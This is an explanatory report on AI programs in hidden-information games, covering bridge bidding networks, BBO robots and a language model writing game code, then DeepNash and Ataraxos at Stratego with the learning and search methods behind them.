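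The earlier forecast most relevant to this result is Whittaker's from 1998, that programs would soon overtake people in technical declarer play but not in the rest of the game. NooK is the best evidence for the first part, although it came 24 years later and the reservation about the robots applies. It isn't evidence for or against the second part.

### Why bidding is hard

A bridge auction has 38 possible calls: 35 bids, from one club to seven no-trumps, plus pass, double and redouble. A double raises the stakes on the opponents' bid, and a redouble raises them again. Go offers far more moves, but bidding is difficult because every bid is both a possible final contract and a message to partner.

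The two purposes often conflict. By a common agreement, a bid of four no-trumps asks how many aces partner holds. Partner might answer five clubs to show none, without wanting to play in clubs. If partner forgets the agreement and passes, the pair has to play in four no-trumps, which neither may want.

Each bid also uses up room. A player can hold any of about 635 billion hands, but an opening bid of one club leaves only 34 higher bids for the rest of the auction, and an opening of three spades leaves 21. Players sometimes open high on a weak hand to take room away from the opponents. A pair that uses its low bids well can exchange more information before the auction becomes dangerously high, so the choice of bidding code affects the score on many deals.

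A program will find such a code hard to improve by trial and error. Suppose a pair uses an opening bid of one diamond to show diamonds, but would do better if the bid showed hearts. If only one player switches to the new meaning, the responder will misread the opener's hand and choose bad contracts. The pair gains only if both switch together. The old code is therefore a kind of equilibrium within the partnership, and a program that tests one player's changes separately will keep it.

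The rules add another difficulty, because partners have to disclose their agreements and an opponent may ask what a bid means. Pairs summarise their methods on a form called a convention card. The computer championship has the same requirement. Levy explains in his report on the 2005 event that each developer had to submit a card covering both bidding and the signals that defenders send through the cards they play. The card was due well in advance so that rival developers had time to enter the information and program defences against it.

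A neural network that has learned to bid on its own uses a code that no one has described. Its developers could list the hands on which it makes each opening bid, as a rough disclosure. Later rounds are much harder to describe because the number of possible auctions is enormous. Without a description, the network's opponents can't prepare for its bids or interpret them properly, and some of its success may come from an advantage that the rules forbid.

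A complete program also has to understand what its opponents disclose about their methods. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch, Bard and colleagues, 2020) mentions partnerships with hundreds of pages of detailed notes, and agreements that let a player ask whether partner holds one specific card. Wrong or overly strict settings for the opponents' methods had already badly hurt Jack's results against Paulissen.

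### Networks that learned to bid

Researchers began by removing most of these difficulties. Yeh, Hsieh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks for auctions in which the opponents always passed and the partners could make only a few bids. The networks did better than WBridge5, a French program by Yves Costel that won the computer championship six times between 2005 and 2018. They also bid instantly, while WBridge5 took considerable time. But with the opponents silent, the partners only had to exchange information, and nobody could interfere or use what they revealed.

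Rong, Qin and An (2019) removed those restrictions in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*. Their system first learned from human experts' bids, then improved through self-play. A separate network estimated what partner held. They found that a player's results depended heavily on partner's cards and much less on the opponents', so working out partner's hand was more useful than locating every missing card.

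Others soon reported larger margins. In 2019 Qucheng Gong and colleagues claimed to have beaten WBridge5 with a network that used no human data. In 2020 Yuandong Tian and colleagues tried changing both partners' strategies together, to improve codes that neither partner could improve alone. Lockhart and colleagues added search to a network trained on WBridge5's own bidding. Kita, Koyamada and colleagues collected all these results in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) and reported the largest margin so far.

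| System | IMPs per deal against WBridge5 | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong, Qin and An, 2019 | +0.25 | not given | 64 |
| Gong and colleagues, 2019 | +0.41 | 0.27 | 64 |
| Tian and colleagues, 2020 | +0.63 | 0.22 | about 1,000 |
| Lockhart and colleagues, 2020 | +0.85 | 0.05 | about 10,000 |
| Kita and colleagues, 2024 | +1.24 | 0.19 | about 1,000 |

The first two results are weak. Ginsberg put the luck in a single deal at 5.5 IMPs, so an average over 64 deals has a standard error of about 0.7, and a margin of 0.25 could easily be chance. The other three margins are too large to be easily explained by chance. If the 2024 program kept up its average, it would win roughly 95% of 64-deal matches against WBridge5.

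Kita and colleagues built their program from standard parts. The network receives 480 yes-or-no inputs: which of the 52 cards the player holds, who made each bid, double and redouble so far, any passes before the first bid, and which sides are vulnerable, meaning they face higher penalties for failure. It returns a probability for each of the 38 possible calls. In the first stage of training, it learned to copy WBridge5's bidding on a million deals. WBridge5 bid those deals using Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system that the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) devised in the 1980s.

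In the second stage, the network bid against earlier versions of itself, chosen at random from the whole course of training. This kept it from cycling through the same strategies as it adapted to its latest version. After each auction, a double-dummy solver's result determined the final contract's score without the network playing any cards, and the network adjusted its bidding to raise that score. The researchers had computed the results for 12.5 million deals beforehand, so training did not have to wait for the solver.

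Kita and colleagues then removed parts of their training method to see which ones mattered. Without the first stage, the network could not beat WBridge5 even with twice as much self-play. This conflicts with a result claimed by Gong's group, which Kita and colleagues could not reproduce despite extensive attempts. They leave the disagreement unresolved. The first stage may matter because Standard American gives partners a shared code that already works tolerably well, while partners who start with random bids have no such code to improve. Go programs learned to play at the highest level from random moves, but they have no partner to communicate with.

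On Ginsberg's scale, a margin of 1.24 IMPs is almost the gap between a club player and an expert. But the margin is measured against WBridge5, and nobody has established how far that program's bidding is from a leading pair's, so it doesn't translate into a human rating. Kita and colleagues themselves doubt that WBridge5 is still a strong opponent. They also think the comparison may be unfair, because the networks trained on double-dummy results and WBridge5 did not. WBridge5 also had no convention card for any of these networks.

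### Bridge code written by a language model

General methods have done much worse. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., September 2026) tested whether a language model could write programs that play many different games. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed changes to the code, an automatic system ran each new version, and the better ones became the starting points for further changes. The search code was the same for every game. The model used each game's rules to write a separate part containing knowledge of that game, such as which bids to consider.

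The researchers repeated the whole process five times and tested the resulting programs against WBridge5. A pair of programs that used search and model-written bridge knowledge averaged between 10% and 16%, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A pair that used a small neural network instead of the written knowledge scored about 5%. The best result in any single run was 37%.

The losses were often enormous. In one run the code gave suit bids a positive value with no upper limit, so the program kept bidding up to contracts it had no chance of making. It lost more than 5,000 points per deal, while making three no-trumps exactly is worth 400 or 600. Search improved on that code's choices, but not enough to make them good. GIB's simulations likewise could not make up for a bad rule about seven diamonds.

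This test used a general method with limited computation, so it doesn't show how well a program designed for bridge would play in 2026. The networks that Kita and colleagues trained had beaten WBridge5 two years earlier. The test also measures language models only indirectly, because Gemini wrote the program but did not bid or play the cards itself. Still, the code that a capable 2026 model wrote from the rules lost most of its deals to WBridge5, which first won the computer championship in 2005.

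### Full bridge in late 2026

Hand-built programs dominated the computer championship long after neural networks had taken over Go. According to the World Computer-Bridge Championship's *History* and later results, Jack won ten of the 18 titles from 2001 to 2018, WBridge5 won six, and Shark Bridge, a Danish program, won two. In 2019 Micro Bridge, from Japan, won its first title. The ACBL reports that it knocked out WBridge5 by 182 IMPs to 140 and then beat Synrey Bridge, from China, by 120 to 35 over 64 deals. The margin over Synrey is almost two standard deviations, so Micro Bridge was probably the better program that year. But no humans enter these events, so a new winner doesn't show that any program has come closer to the best human players.

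Bridge Base Online (BBO), a large internet bridge club, sometimes compares its robots with people by having the robots replay tournaments that its members have already finished. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* gives the results of one November's simulations, without stating the year. The simulations used matchpoints, in which a player scores according to how many others they beat on each deal and 50% is average. Two of the robots were versions of GIB, which BBO has used and refined since 2005. The other two were Ben, a neural program that BBO trained on hundreds of millions of deals its members had played, and a stronger version called Big Ben.

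| Tournament | Human field | Advanced GIB | Big Ben | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Super Sunday | 17,549 | 61.6%, 2,129th | 60.3%, 2,683rd | 56.5%, 4,762nd |
| Zenith Daylong | 1,783 | 54.2%, 541st | 55.8%, 407th | 51.0%, 852nd |
| Stars & Platinum, declarer play only | 644 | 56.6%, 57th | 53.3%, 165th | 50.0%, 313th |

The old program usually did better than the new ones. It placed best in the event that tested only declarer play, finishing in the top tenth of the field. In the Zenith event, which BBO describes as having notably strong players, Big Ben finished ahead of the old program.

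The rankings probably make the robots look weaker than they were, because BBO compared each robot's average score over hundreds or thousands of deals with the scores of people who had played only a few, some of whom were lucky. But Advanced GIB also had an advantage. It is the partner and the opponent in almost all of BBO's premium games, so when it takes a human's seat in one, it plays with and against copies of itself and understands its partner's bids perfectly. The tournaments show that robots are better than the average BBO player, but not how they would do against a leading pair that could prepare for them.

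Kita and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated a program that consistently outperforms top human players at bridge. No match published since then appears to have changed this. A match that could settle the question would need a program that bids, declares and defends, opponents who know its methods, and several hundred deals. Without one, nobody knows whether the strongest program that could be built today would lose to top players. Researchers have trained networks that bid much better than WBridge5, and NooK outscored champions as declarer under controlled conditions, but nobody has publicly tested a program with both skills at that standard against a leading pair.

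## DeepNash at Stratego, 2022

### Expectations before 2022

Before 2022, programs had done worse at Stratego than at bridge, even though Stratego players have no partner and no bidding code to agree on. The bridge program Jack nearly matched strong Dutch pairs in 2005. Satz (2011) wrote in the ICGA Journal that Stratego programming was "still in its infancy". The best programs sometimes beat average players but had little chance against experts. Satz thought this was partly because most programmers had borrowed their methods from games like chess, where nothing is hidden.

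Others who worked on the problem had similar results. In Maastricht University's *Stratego*, an undated web page from before DeepNash, a group of games researchers wrote that people often beat the programs easily, and attributed this to bluffing. Tunru (2012), in *Feasibility of Applying a Genetic Algorithm to Playing Stratego*, repeatedly changed a program's settings and kept the versions that played best. The resulting program could match others, but Tunru thought it would have to improve drastically to challenge people. Schoenmakers (2021), in *AI for Stratego*, reported that chess-style methods still played poorly.

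Nobody appears to have published a dated forecast for Stratego or offered a bet like Zia Mahmood's. The closest is a 2017 blog post by a Stratego enthusiast, *Could a Stratego AI best human players?* The blogger thought that humans had the edge at bluffing but that a program would learn faster overall, because it could play so many games against itself. Starting from a figure for chess, the blogger estimated that a program could play 8.8 million games of Stratego in four hours, while a person might manage eight.

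That rough estimate was fairly accurate. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, which would take 104 days at the blogger's rate, and one of its developers recalled to Sokota and colleagues that training had taken two to three months. But the blogger named no year, so the post doesn't count as a forecast of when programs would catch up.

The most pessimistic view comes second-hand from Thorsten Jungblut, who owns the Stratego website Gravon. He recalled in 2022 that many players had thought no program would ever give humans real competition. He made the remark in the supplement to the DeepNash paper, after the program had succeeded on his site, and did not name the players.

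Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had written a master's thesis in 2007 about his own Stratego program, also gives his reaction there. He said that DeepNash's level of play surprised him, and that he had never seen or heard of a program that came close to beating an experienced player. De Boer had advised DeepMind since June 2021 and is a co-author of the paper, so he was not neutral about DeepNash. But he was well placed to judge the earlier programs, and his low opinion of them agrees with what Satz had written a decade before.

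### Why DeepMind did without search

In *Stratego, the art of war*, a 2007 profile in the Delft university newspaper Delta, de Boer explained that a chess player has to look as far ahead as possible, while a Stratego player has to think backwards, remembering earlier moves and working out what they imply. Strong poker programs do a mathematical version of both, searching ahead from the current position and tracking how likely each private hand is, given the betting so far.

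Stratego has far too many possible setups for a program to track them in this way. Perolat and colleagues add that a Stratego game doesn't divide into parts that a program can analyse separately, as a poker hand does. It is also hard to tell which of several hundred moves decided the result.

Stratego was also too large for the usual poker training method, counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a table with an entry for every situation a player could face. Each entry holds a running total of how much better each action would have done than the player's actual choices, and the program favours the actions with the largest totals. Researchers had used compressed tables for games with up to 10<sup>14</sup> situations, but Stratego is more than a hundred orders of magnitude larger.

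DeepMind's program, DeepNash, chooses moves with a neural network. It doesn't look ahead or explicitly estimate how the opponent has arranged the hidden pieces, so any inference about them has to happen inside the network. The network receives the visible position, the last 40 moves and what the rules alone reveal about each piece. For instance, a piece that has moved can't be a bomb or the Flag. The network assigns each possible move a probability, and DeepNash picks one at random according to those probabilities.

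Karl Tuyls, one of the project's leaders, concluded that Stratego "does not require search techniques to solve it", in a news report that Slashdot's *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego* reposted. DeepNash showed that a program could reach a high level without search, but "solve" is too strong for a program that still lost games to people. The difficulty with poker methods was scale, which didn't mean that search was useless in Stratego. The later program Ataraxos used a less computationally demanding form of search with good results.

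### Why self-play can go round in circles

A program that learns only from games against itself may never settle on a strategy. Perolat and colleagues illustrate their remedy with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Suppose Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and loses a dollar to him if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses at random and shows heads half the time.

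Suppose instead that Ann and Bob start somewhere else and gradually learn from experience. Each increases the probability of any action that does better than their current average. A standard equation for this, the replicator dynamics, is

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × [Q(a) − Q<sub>avg</sub>]

where π(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is its average reward against the opponent's current policy, and Q<sub>avg</sub> is the player's average reward over all their actions. If Ann starts by showing heads 80% of the time and Bob 50%, the equation takes them through these stages.

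| Stage | Ann shows heads | Bob shows heads | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | Bob, by showing more tails |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | Ann, by showing more tails |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | Bob, by showing more heads |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | Ann, by showing more heads |

After the fourth stage they return to the first, and the cycle repeats forever. Both keep learning, but neither gets any closer to the equilibrium. If they learn in large steps instead of continuously, they move further away from it.

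Over a full cycle, both players show heads an average of 50% of the time, which is the equilibrium. Regret minimisation therefore uses the average of all its past policies. This is easy with a table but awkward with a neural network, because a program has to store every past version or train another network to imitate their average, which introduces errors. Other researchers had trained programs against their own past versions, as Kita and colleagues later did at bridge. Perolat and colleagues wanted the latest policy to settle at the equilibrium without averaging, with a mathematical reason to expect that it would.

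### Regularised Nash dynamics

Their algorithm, regularised Nash dynamics or R-NaD, gives each player a reference policy and penalises departures from it. If Ann plays a and Bob plays b, her ordinary reward r(a, b) becomes

r′(a, b) = r(a, b) − η ln[π(a) / π<sub>ref</sub>(a)] + η ln[ρ(b) / ρ<sub>ref</sub>(b)]

Here π is Ann's policy, ρ is Bob's, and the subscript marks their reference policies. The number η sets the size of the penalty. The first logarithm lowers Ann's reward when she plays an action that she now uses more often than her reference policy does, and raises it when she plays one that she uses less often. The second adds Bob's penalty, calculated the same way, to Ann's reward, so the game is still zero-sum.

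Suppose that in the first stage in the table, the reference policy is 50% heads for both players and η is 0.2. Bob is showing heads half the time, so in the ordinary game heads and tails are equally good for Ann, and she stays at 80% heads until he changes how often he shows heads. With the penalty, each heads costs her about 9 cents and each tails earns her about 18, so she starts moving back towards 50% at once. The same pull acts on both players at every stage and turns the cycle into an inward spiral. For the exact version of the algorithm, a measure of the players' distance from the resting point shrinks at least exponentially, at a rate set by η.

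Learning settles at the equilibrium of the game with penalties, which usually differs from that of the original game. In an example from Perolat and colleagues, both reference policies show heads 99.9% of the time, and learning settles with Ann showing heads about 90% of the time and Bob about 26%. Bob has partly learned to exploit how often Ann shows heads, but the penalty keeps both players from moving further from their reference policies.

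R-NaD then makes this result the new reference policy and starts again. In the example, the second round settles at about 47% heads for Ann and 39% for Bob, and the third at 48% and 50%. After the fourth, both are within half a percentage point of the equilibrium. A larger η makes each round settle faster and more steadily but keeps the players closer to the old reference, so they may need more rounds.

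### From pennies to Stratego

The researchers trained DeepNash with the same three steps, with some approximations. They could not run each round until the network's policy had completely settled, so they changed the reference after a set number of learning steps, at first every 10,000 and later less often. They also moved gradually from the old penalty to the new one. The full run took 7.21 million learning steps, with 768 games in each, on 1,024 of Google's specialised processors. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices.

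DeepNash learned to arrange its pieces in the same training run. It places them one at a time, beginning with the Flag and the bombs, and can produce billions of different setups. It nearly always puts the Flag on the back row, usually behind bombs. De Boer and other experts approve of it sometimes leaving the Flag without bombs, because opponents who can rely on finding bombs around the Flag have an easier time late in the game.

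The guarantee of convergence doesn't carry over to a neural network that only approximates each step. The direct way to check how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium would be to train an opponent to beat it and see how well that opponent did. Perolat and colleagues considered finding the best such opponent computationally intractable in Stratego. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in their announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, that equilibrium play is unexploitable over time. That is true of an exact equilibrium, but nobody measured how exploitable DeepNash was.

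DeepNash's network gave every legal move, even terrible ones, some probability of being played. A player who blunders on one turn in a thousand has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 500 turns, and a patient opponent could move pieces back and forth while waiting for a blunder. The researchers therefore made DeepNash discard moves with a probability below 3% and round the remaining probabilities.

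De Boer's practice games exposed other errors, and the team added rules to prevent them. Under one rule, if an unknown piece could have attacked the Marshal, the highest-ranking piece, earlier in the game and did not, DeepNash assumes that it isn't the Spy. Another rule looks two steps ahead and removes a move if even a very favourable outcome would leave DeepNash worse off. This is a small amount of search, and it affected less than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon. Neither rule significantly improved DeepNash's results against a copy of itself without them, but both seemed to prevent mistakes against people, evidently because self-play had left some faults that a copy could not exploit.

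R-NaD may also have been more elaborate than such games require. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play to train a program for another strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They did find that a running average of the network's parameters played consistently better than the latest version. Generals.io is a different game, so this doesn't show that plain self-play would have worked for Stratego in 2022, but it suggests that the cycling seen in matching pennies need not prevent plain self-play from succeeding in a large game.

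### Results against programs

DeepNash first played eight existing programs, none of which it had met in training. It won all 30 games against Probe, which had won the Computer Stratego World Championship three times, and all 30 against Master of the Flag, another former champion. It played 800 games against each of the other six and won 97.1% to 100% of them. Most of its few losses to Celsius1.1 came when that program gambled by capturing pieces early with a high-ranking piece. The gamble usually failed, but occasionally won so much material that DeepNash could not recover.

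These results show that DeepNash was far better than earlier programs, but not how it compared with experts, because the earlier programs played only at an amateur level. The results can't even distinguish between two strong programs, since Ataraxos, which is much stronger than DeepNash, later did about as well against five of the same opponents, winning 97 to 99 games out of 100.

### Fifty games on Gravon

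DeepNash played against people on Gravon over two weeks in early April 2022 and won 42 of 50 ranked matches, or 84%. If the 50 matches were a fair sample, its true winning rate against those opponents was probably between 71% and 92%. The researchers left three matches out of the rating calculation, two because an earlier version of the program had played them and one because a human error ran out the clock.

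| Gravon ranking | First | Second | DeepNash, third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1868 | 1831 | 1799 |
| All-time, from 2002 | 1876 | 1823 | 1778 |

DeepNash also bluffed successfully, although the Maastricht group and the 2017 blogger had both seen bluffing as a human strength. In one game it used an unidentified Scout, a low-ranking piece, to chase a high-ranking Colonel. The opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal and lost the Spy trying to ambush it. In another game DeepNash had lost a Major and a Colonel but had found out where most of the opponent's strongest pieces were, while its own strongest pieces remained hidden. The network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. Perolat and colleagues chose these games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often such play succeeded. Self-play had rewarded DeepNash for being hard to read, much as bluffing helped Ann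 in the poker example.

Even a perfect player might not win every game of Stratego. In a discussion of sanxiyn's post *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game* (2022) on the forum LessWrong, one reader said they would have predicted a winning rate below 84%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a reasonably strong player who took big risks could beat even a perfect opponent 10 to 20% of the time. Sanxiyn, a Stratego player, agreed that experts could do this but thought novices could not. If they were right, failing to win eight games out of 50 would not in itself be a sign of weakness, and who the opponents were matters more.

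### How strong the opponents were

Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash's opponents as top human players, and Gravon as by far the largest Stratego site. Sokota and colleagues disagree, judging the opponents to have been far below the best humans. They report that most players had left Gravon by the time of the test, and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. They developed a rival program, so they had a reason to find fault, but they cite Gravon's public records.

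DeepNash's own rating gives them some support. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player who scores 84% is about 290 points stronger than their opponents. Gravon's rating system works in a similar way. If its points are worth about the same, DeepNash's rating of 1799 and 84% score imply that its opponents averaged about 1500, more than 300 points below the two leaders. This estimate is rough, because 50 games may not have been enough for the rating to settle. The rating system also gives less credit for beating weak players, so easy wins alone don't explain DeepNash's third place.

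According to Sokota and colleagues, the opponents did not know that they were playing a machine or taking part in an official test. They may not have tried their hardest, and they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes that programs make. They also did not know that DeepNash's policy was fixed, which meant that a tactic that worked once could safely be tried again. Gert-Jan Paulissen had used this kind of knowledge to beat Jack heavily at bridge. Even an opponent who fully knows an equilibrium strategy should be unable to exploit it, but the Gravon games did not test whether this was true of DeepNash's strategy.

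The results support calling DeepNash human-level compared with the people playing ranked games on Gravon in April 2022. The paper's phrase "human expert level" is defensible if an expert means a strong regular player on the site, but the announcement's claim that Stratego "has now been mastered" goes too far. *Why do we care about Stratego?* (2022), a TU Delft news item, went further and said that AI now played better than the top humans, but two people ranked above DeepNash on both of Gravon's lists.

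De Boer expected DeepNash to do very well if it entered the World Championship. At the 2023 championship, DeepMind's program played demonstration games against people there, winning 19 and losing nine. That is a good score against serious players, and in this sense de Boer was right. But Sokota and colleagues report that the program lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. One of them was Pim Niemeijer, a multiple world champion, who stayed ahead of Stratego programs until he lost to Ataraxos in 2025.

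## Ataraxos at Stratego, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Pim Niemeijer played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against a new program, Ataraxos, which won 15, lost one and drew four. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford built the program. They trained it for less than $8,000, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l’IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026). In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) call its level "vastly superhuman". *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

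### Twenty games against Niemeijer

Niemeijer was a far tougher opponent than those DeepNash had played on the Gravon website. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the series, credits him with four world championships, 15 Dutch championships, two online world championships and more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. George Franka, the only person to have played in every world championship since 1997, calls him "the best Stratego player ever."

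If a draw counts as half a win, Ataraxos scored 17 out of 20, or 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 points on the Elo scale. DeepNash scored almost the same on Gravon, 84%, but its opponents were probably much weaker than the man Ataraxos played, who has a good claim to be the best player of all time. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, told the developers that margins between top players are usually very thin, because nobody can play Stratego without taking risks.

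Luck is an unlikely explanation. Ataraxos won 15 of the 16 games that were not drawn. If the players were equally good, all 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible sequences of wins and losses would be equally likely. Ataraxos would win exactly 15 games in 16 of those sequences and all 16 games in one, so the chance of a result at least this good would be 17 in 65,536, or about one in 3,900.

The games were not independent, although that calculation treats them as if they were. Niemeijer played the same program every time, so what he learned in one game could help him in the next. A run of losses could also have discouraged him or led him to take bigger risks. These effects work in opposite directions, and the calculated odds are only a rough guide. Tiredness is unlikely to have mattered much, since he averaged about one game a day.

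Ataraxos also played with a fixed strategy, and Niemeijer knew this. Vincent de Boer, DeepMind's adviser on DeepNash, considered it a large handicap. If a program hides its Flag in the same corner in half its games, an opponent who notices this after ten games can attack that corner from then on. The program will keep using the corner, whereas a human player would soon stop.

An exact equilibrium strategy would have had no weakness to exploit, so the series tested how exploitable Ataraxos was, which the Gravon games had not done for DeepNash. But the series was short, so a weakness that appeared in one game out of ten would have come up only about twice, and Niemeijer would have had to recognise it among the random variation in the program's play.

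### Forty games at the world championship

Ataraxos faced more opponents at the 2025 world championship, held from 1 to 3 August, where it played 40 demonstration games. Actu Alt Plus reports that it won 38 and lost two. People may not try as hard in a demonstration as in a tournament game, and a championship field includes players well below Niemeijer's standard, but the result still makes it hard to argue that Ataraxos did well against Niemeijer only because his style suited it.

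These games can be roughly compared with those of DeepNash, DeepMind's program, which won 19 and lost nine at the 2023 championship. If the two programs had been equally strong and had faced equally strong opponents, a gap this large in Ataraxos's favour would have arisen by chance about 0.4% of the time. But the opponents were different, the games were two years apart, and the two programs never played each other.

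Paul Christiano guessed in 2022 that a reasonably strong player who took big risks could beat even a perfect Stratego player 10 to 20% of the time. People beat Ataraxos in three of the 60 games, or 5%. With so few games, a true rate of 10% is still possible, but 20% now looks much too high, unless the players avoided the kind of gamble he had in mind.

The older expectations are easier to judge. Gravon's owner had recalled players who thought no program would ever compete with humans, and those players were wrong. The games researchers who explained the programs' weakness by people's skill at bluffing were also wrong, if they expected that advantage to last. Gabriele Farina, the senior member of the Ataraxos team, now says in MIT News' *Games people — and machines — play* that "machines are far better at bluffing than humans". That is a fair description of Stratego and poker, where bluffing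 means making the same choice with different hidden pieces or cards, but it doesn't show that machines are better at deceiving people in conversation.

DeepMind's announcement in 2022 that Stratego "has now been mastered" was about three years early.

### Learning in smaller steps

Ataraxos, like DeepNash, learned entirely from self-play. Its training made large changes to the policy at first and much smaller ones later.

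Matching pennies shows why the size of the changes matters. Ann wins when the coins match, and Bob wins when they differ. If Bob shows heads 51% of the time, heads is slightly better for Ann. But if she switches to showing heads every time, Bob can win every round by showing tails. She then has to switch to tails, he has to switch back to heads, and both end up much further from the equilibrium than they started. If she moves only from 50% heads to 51%, she gains a little and gives Bob almost nothing to exploit.

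Small changes would waste a lot of time at the start, when a program that moves at random still has to learn lessons that hold whatever the opponent does, such as not attacking a known bomb with its Marshal. Large changes become dangerous later, when more of its remaining choices resemble matching pennies, where the right choice depends on what the opponent expects.

DeepNash's reference policies served the same purpose, which was to limit how far learning can run after the latest version of the opponent.

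### Guessing the pieces, then searching

The larger difference from DeepNash is what Ataraxos does during a game. A belief model estimates the likely identities of the opponent's hidden pieces and updates the estimate as the game goes on. The identities depend on one another. For instance, each side has only one Marshal, so if one hidden piece is the Marshal, none of the others can be.

A Stratego program can't keep a probability for every possible setup, as poker programs do for every hand, but it can sample likely arrangements from a belief model and search only those. The accuracy of an average depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of possibilities. If a program estimates its chance of winning from 100 random samples and the answer is near 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points, whether the opponent has 1,326 possible poker hands or 10<sup>33</sup>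 possible Stratego setups.

It does matter whether the proposals are realistic. Jack had gone badly wrong at bridge when its settings excluded the hand an opponent held. A belief model trained on self-play could make a similar mistake against a person who arranges their pieces in a way the program never does. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for such arrangements, and he won only one game.

With the sampled arrangements in hand, Ataraxos briefly trains itself further on the current position. Its developers describe this search as a damped self-play update, Actu Alt Plus reports. "Damped" means that the new policy for the position has to stay fairly close to the old one. The simplest textbook form of such an update is

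π<sub>new</sub>(a) = π(a) × e<sup>Q(a)/λ</sup> / Z

where π(a) is the old probability of move a, Q(a) is how well the move did on average in the search, and λ sets the strength of the damping. Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a program's Colonel stands next to an unidentified piece, and the policy is to attack 30% of the time and retreat 70%. In the search, attacking wins 62% of games and retreating wins 50%. The formula then raises the probability of attacking to 44% if λ is 0.2, and to 83% if λ is 0.05. With no damping (λ = 0), the program always attacks.

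By these numbers, always attacking is best against an opponent who expects the usual mixture, which is what the search assumed. If the Colonel attacked every time, the opponent could infer from a retreat that the piece was not the Colonel and adjust, and the 62% might no longer be right. A smaller change gives the opponent less to gain by adjusting.

This kind of search also avoids a mistake that GIB made at bridge, which was to value plays as if it would guess correctly later, when it would have to guess without seeing the hidden cards. In self-play, each copy of the program chooses its moves using only information available to its own player, so putting off a guess helps only if the delay brings new information.

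### What the 2022 view got right

DeepNash's developers had rejected poker's search methods, partly because Stratego games are so long (DeepMind, 2022). Farina also says that poker techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting" (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

The 2022 view was therefore correct about the methods of the time, but Farina's team found a way to search without listing every possibility. The games against people don't show how much of Ataraxos's strength comes from this search and how much from better training.

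Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, also got search to work in a game with a lot of hidden information. Their program, Obscuro, plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. It was significantly stronger than the best earlier program and than human players, including the world's best.

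Zhang and Sandholm describe Fog of War chess as the largest turn-based, zero-sum game, by amount of hidden information, in which a program has reached superhuman level. That claim no longer holds now that Ataraxos has reached that level at Stratego. A full set of 16 opposing chess pieces can be placed on an empty board in about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> ways, some ten orders of magnitude fewer than the equivalent number for Stratego.

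### The price

| | DeepMind's program | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 of Google's specialised processors | 16 graphics cards |
| Estimated training cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search during a game | almost none | on sampled arrangements |
| Main test | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws against Niemeijer |
| World championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

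On these figures, DeepNash cost at least 375 times as much to train as Ataraxos. The DeepNash estimate comes from the Ataraxos team, which had an interest in showing a large difference, but the gap would still be wide even if the estimate were ten times too high. MIT News gives a slightly higher upper limit of $10,000 for Ataraxos's training cost.

Neither figure is the full cost of the research, because a training cost leaves out salaries and usually the earlier experiments that showed which settings worked. Ataraxos's developers also had an advantage over DeepMind's, since DeepNash had already shown that self-play could produce a strong Stratego player. Search also moves some of the expense from training to play, because the program has to compute more for every move.

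The low cost still matters for forecasting. In 2025 a university group beat the best Stratego players for less than the price of a used car, though in 2022 an observer could reasonably have expected this to take an even larger budget than DeepNash's. A forecast based on how much a company might be willing to spend would have missed this.

### General methods in other games

Specialists had long assumed that games with hidden information needed learning algorithms built on game theory. The general-purpose alternative is policy gradient methods, which date from the 1990s. In these methods, a network plays the game, and training makes a move more likely if the result was better than the network had predicted.

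A group that included several of Ataraxos's developers tested the assumption on five games: two versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves, two similar versions of the board game Hex, and Liar's Dice. They scored each network by its exploitability, which is how much it would lose to an opponent who knew its strategy perfectly but not its hidden information. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. But if Ann shows heads 60% of the time at matching pennies, such an opponent always shows tails and wins an average of 20 cents a round from her.

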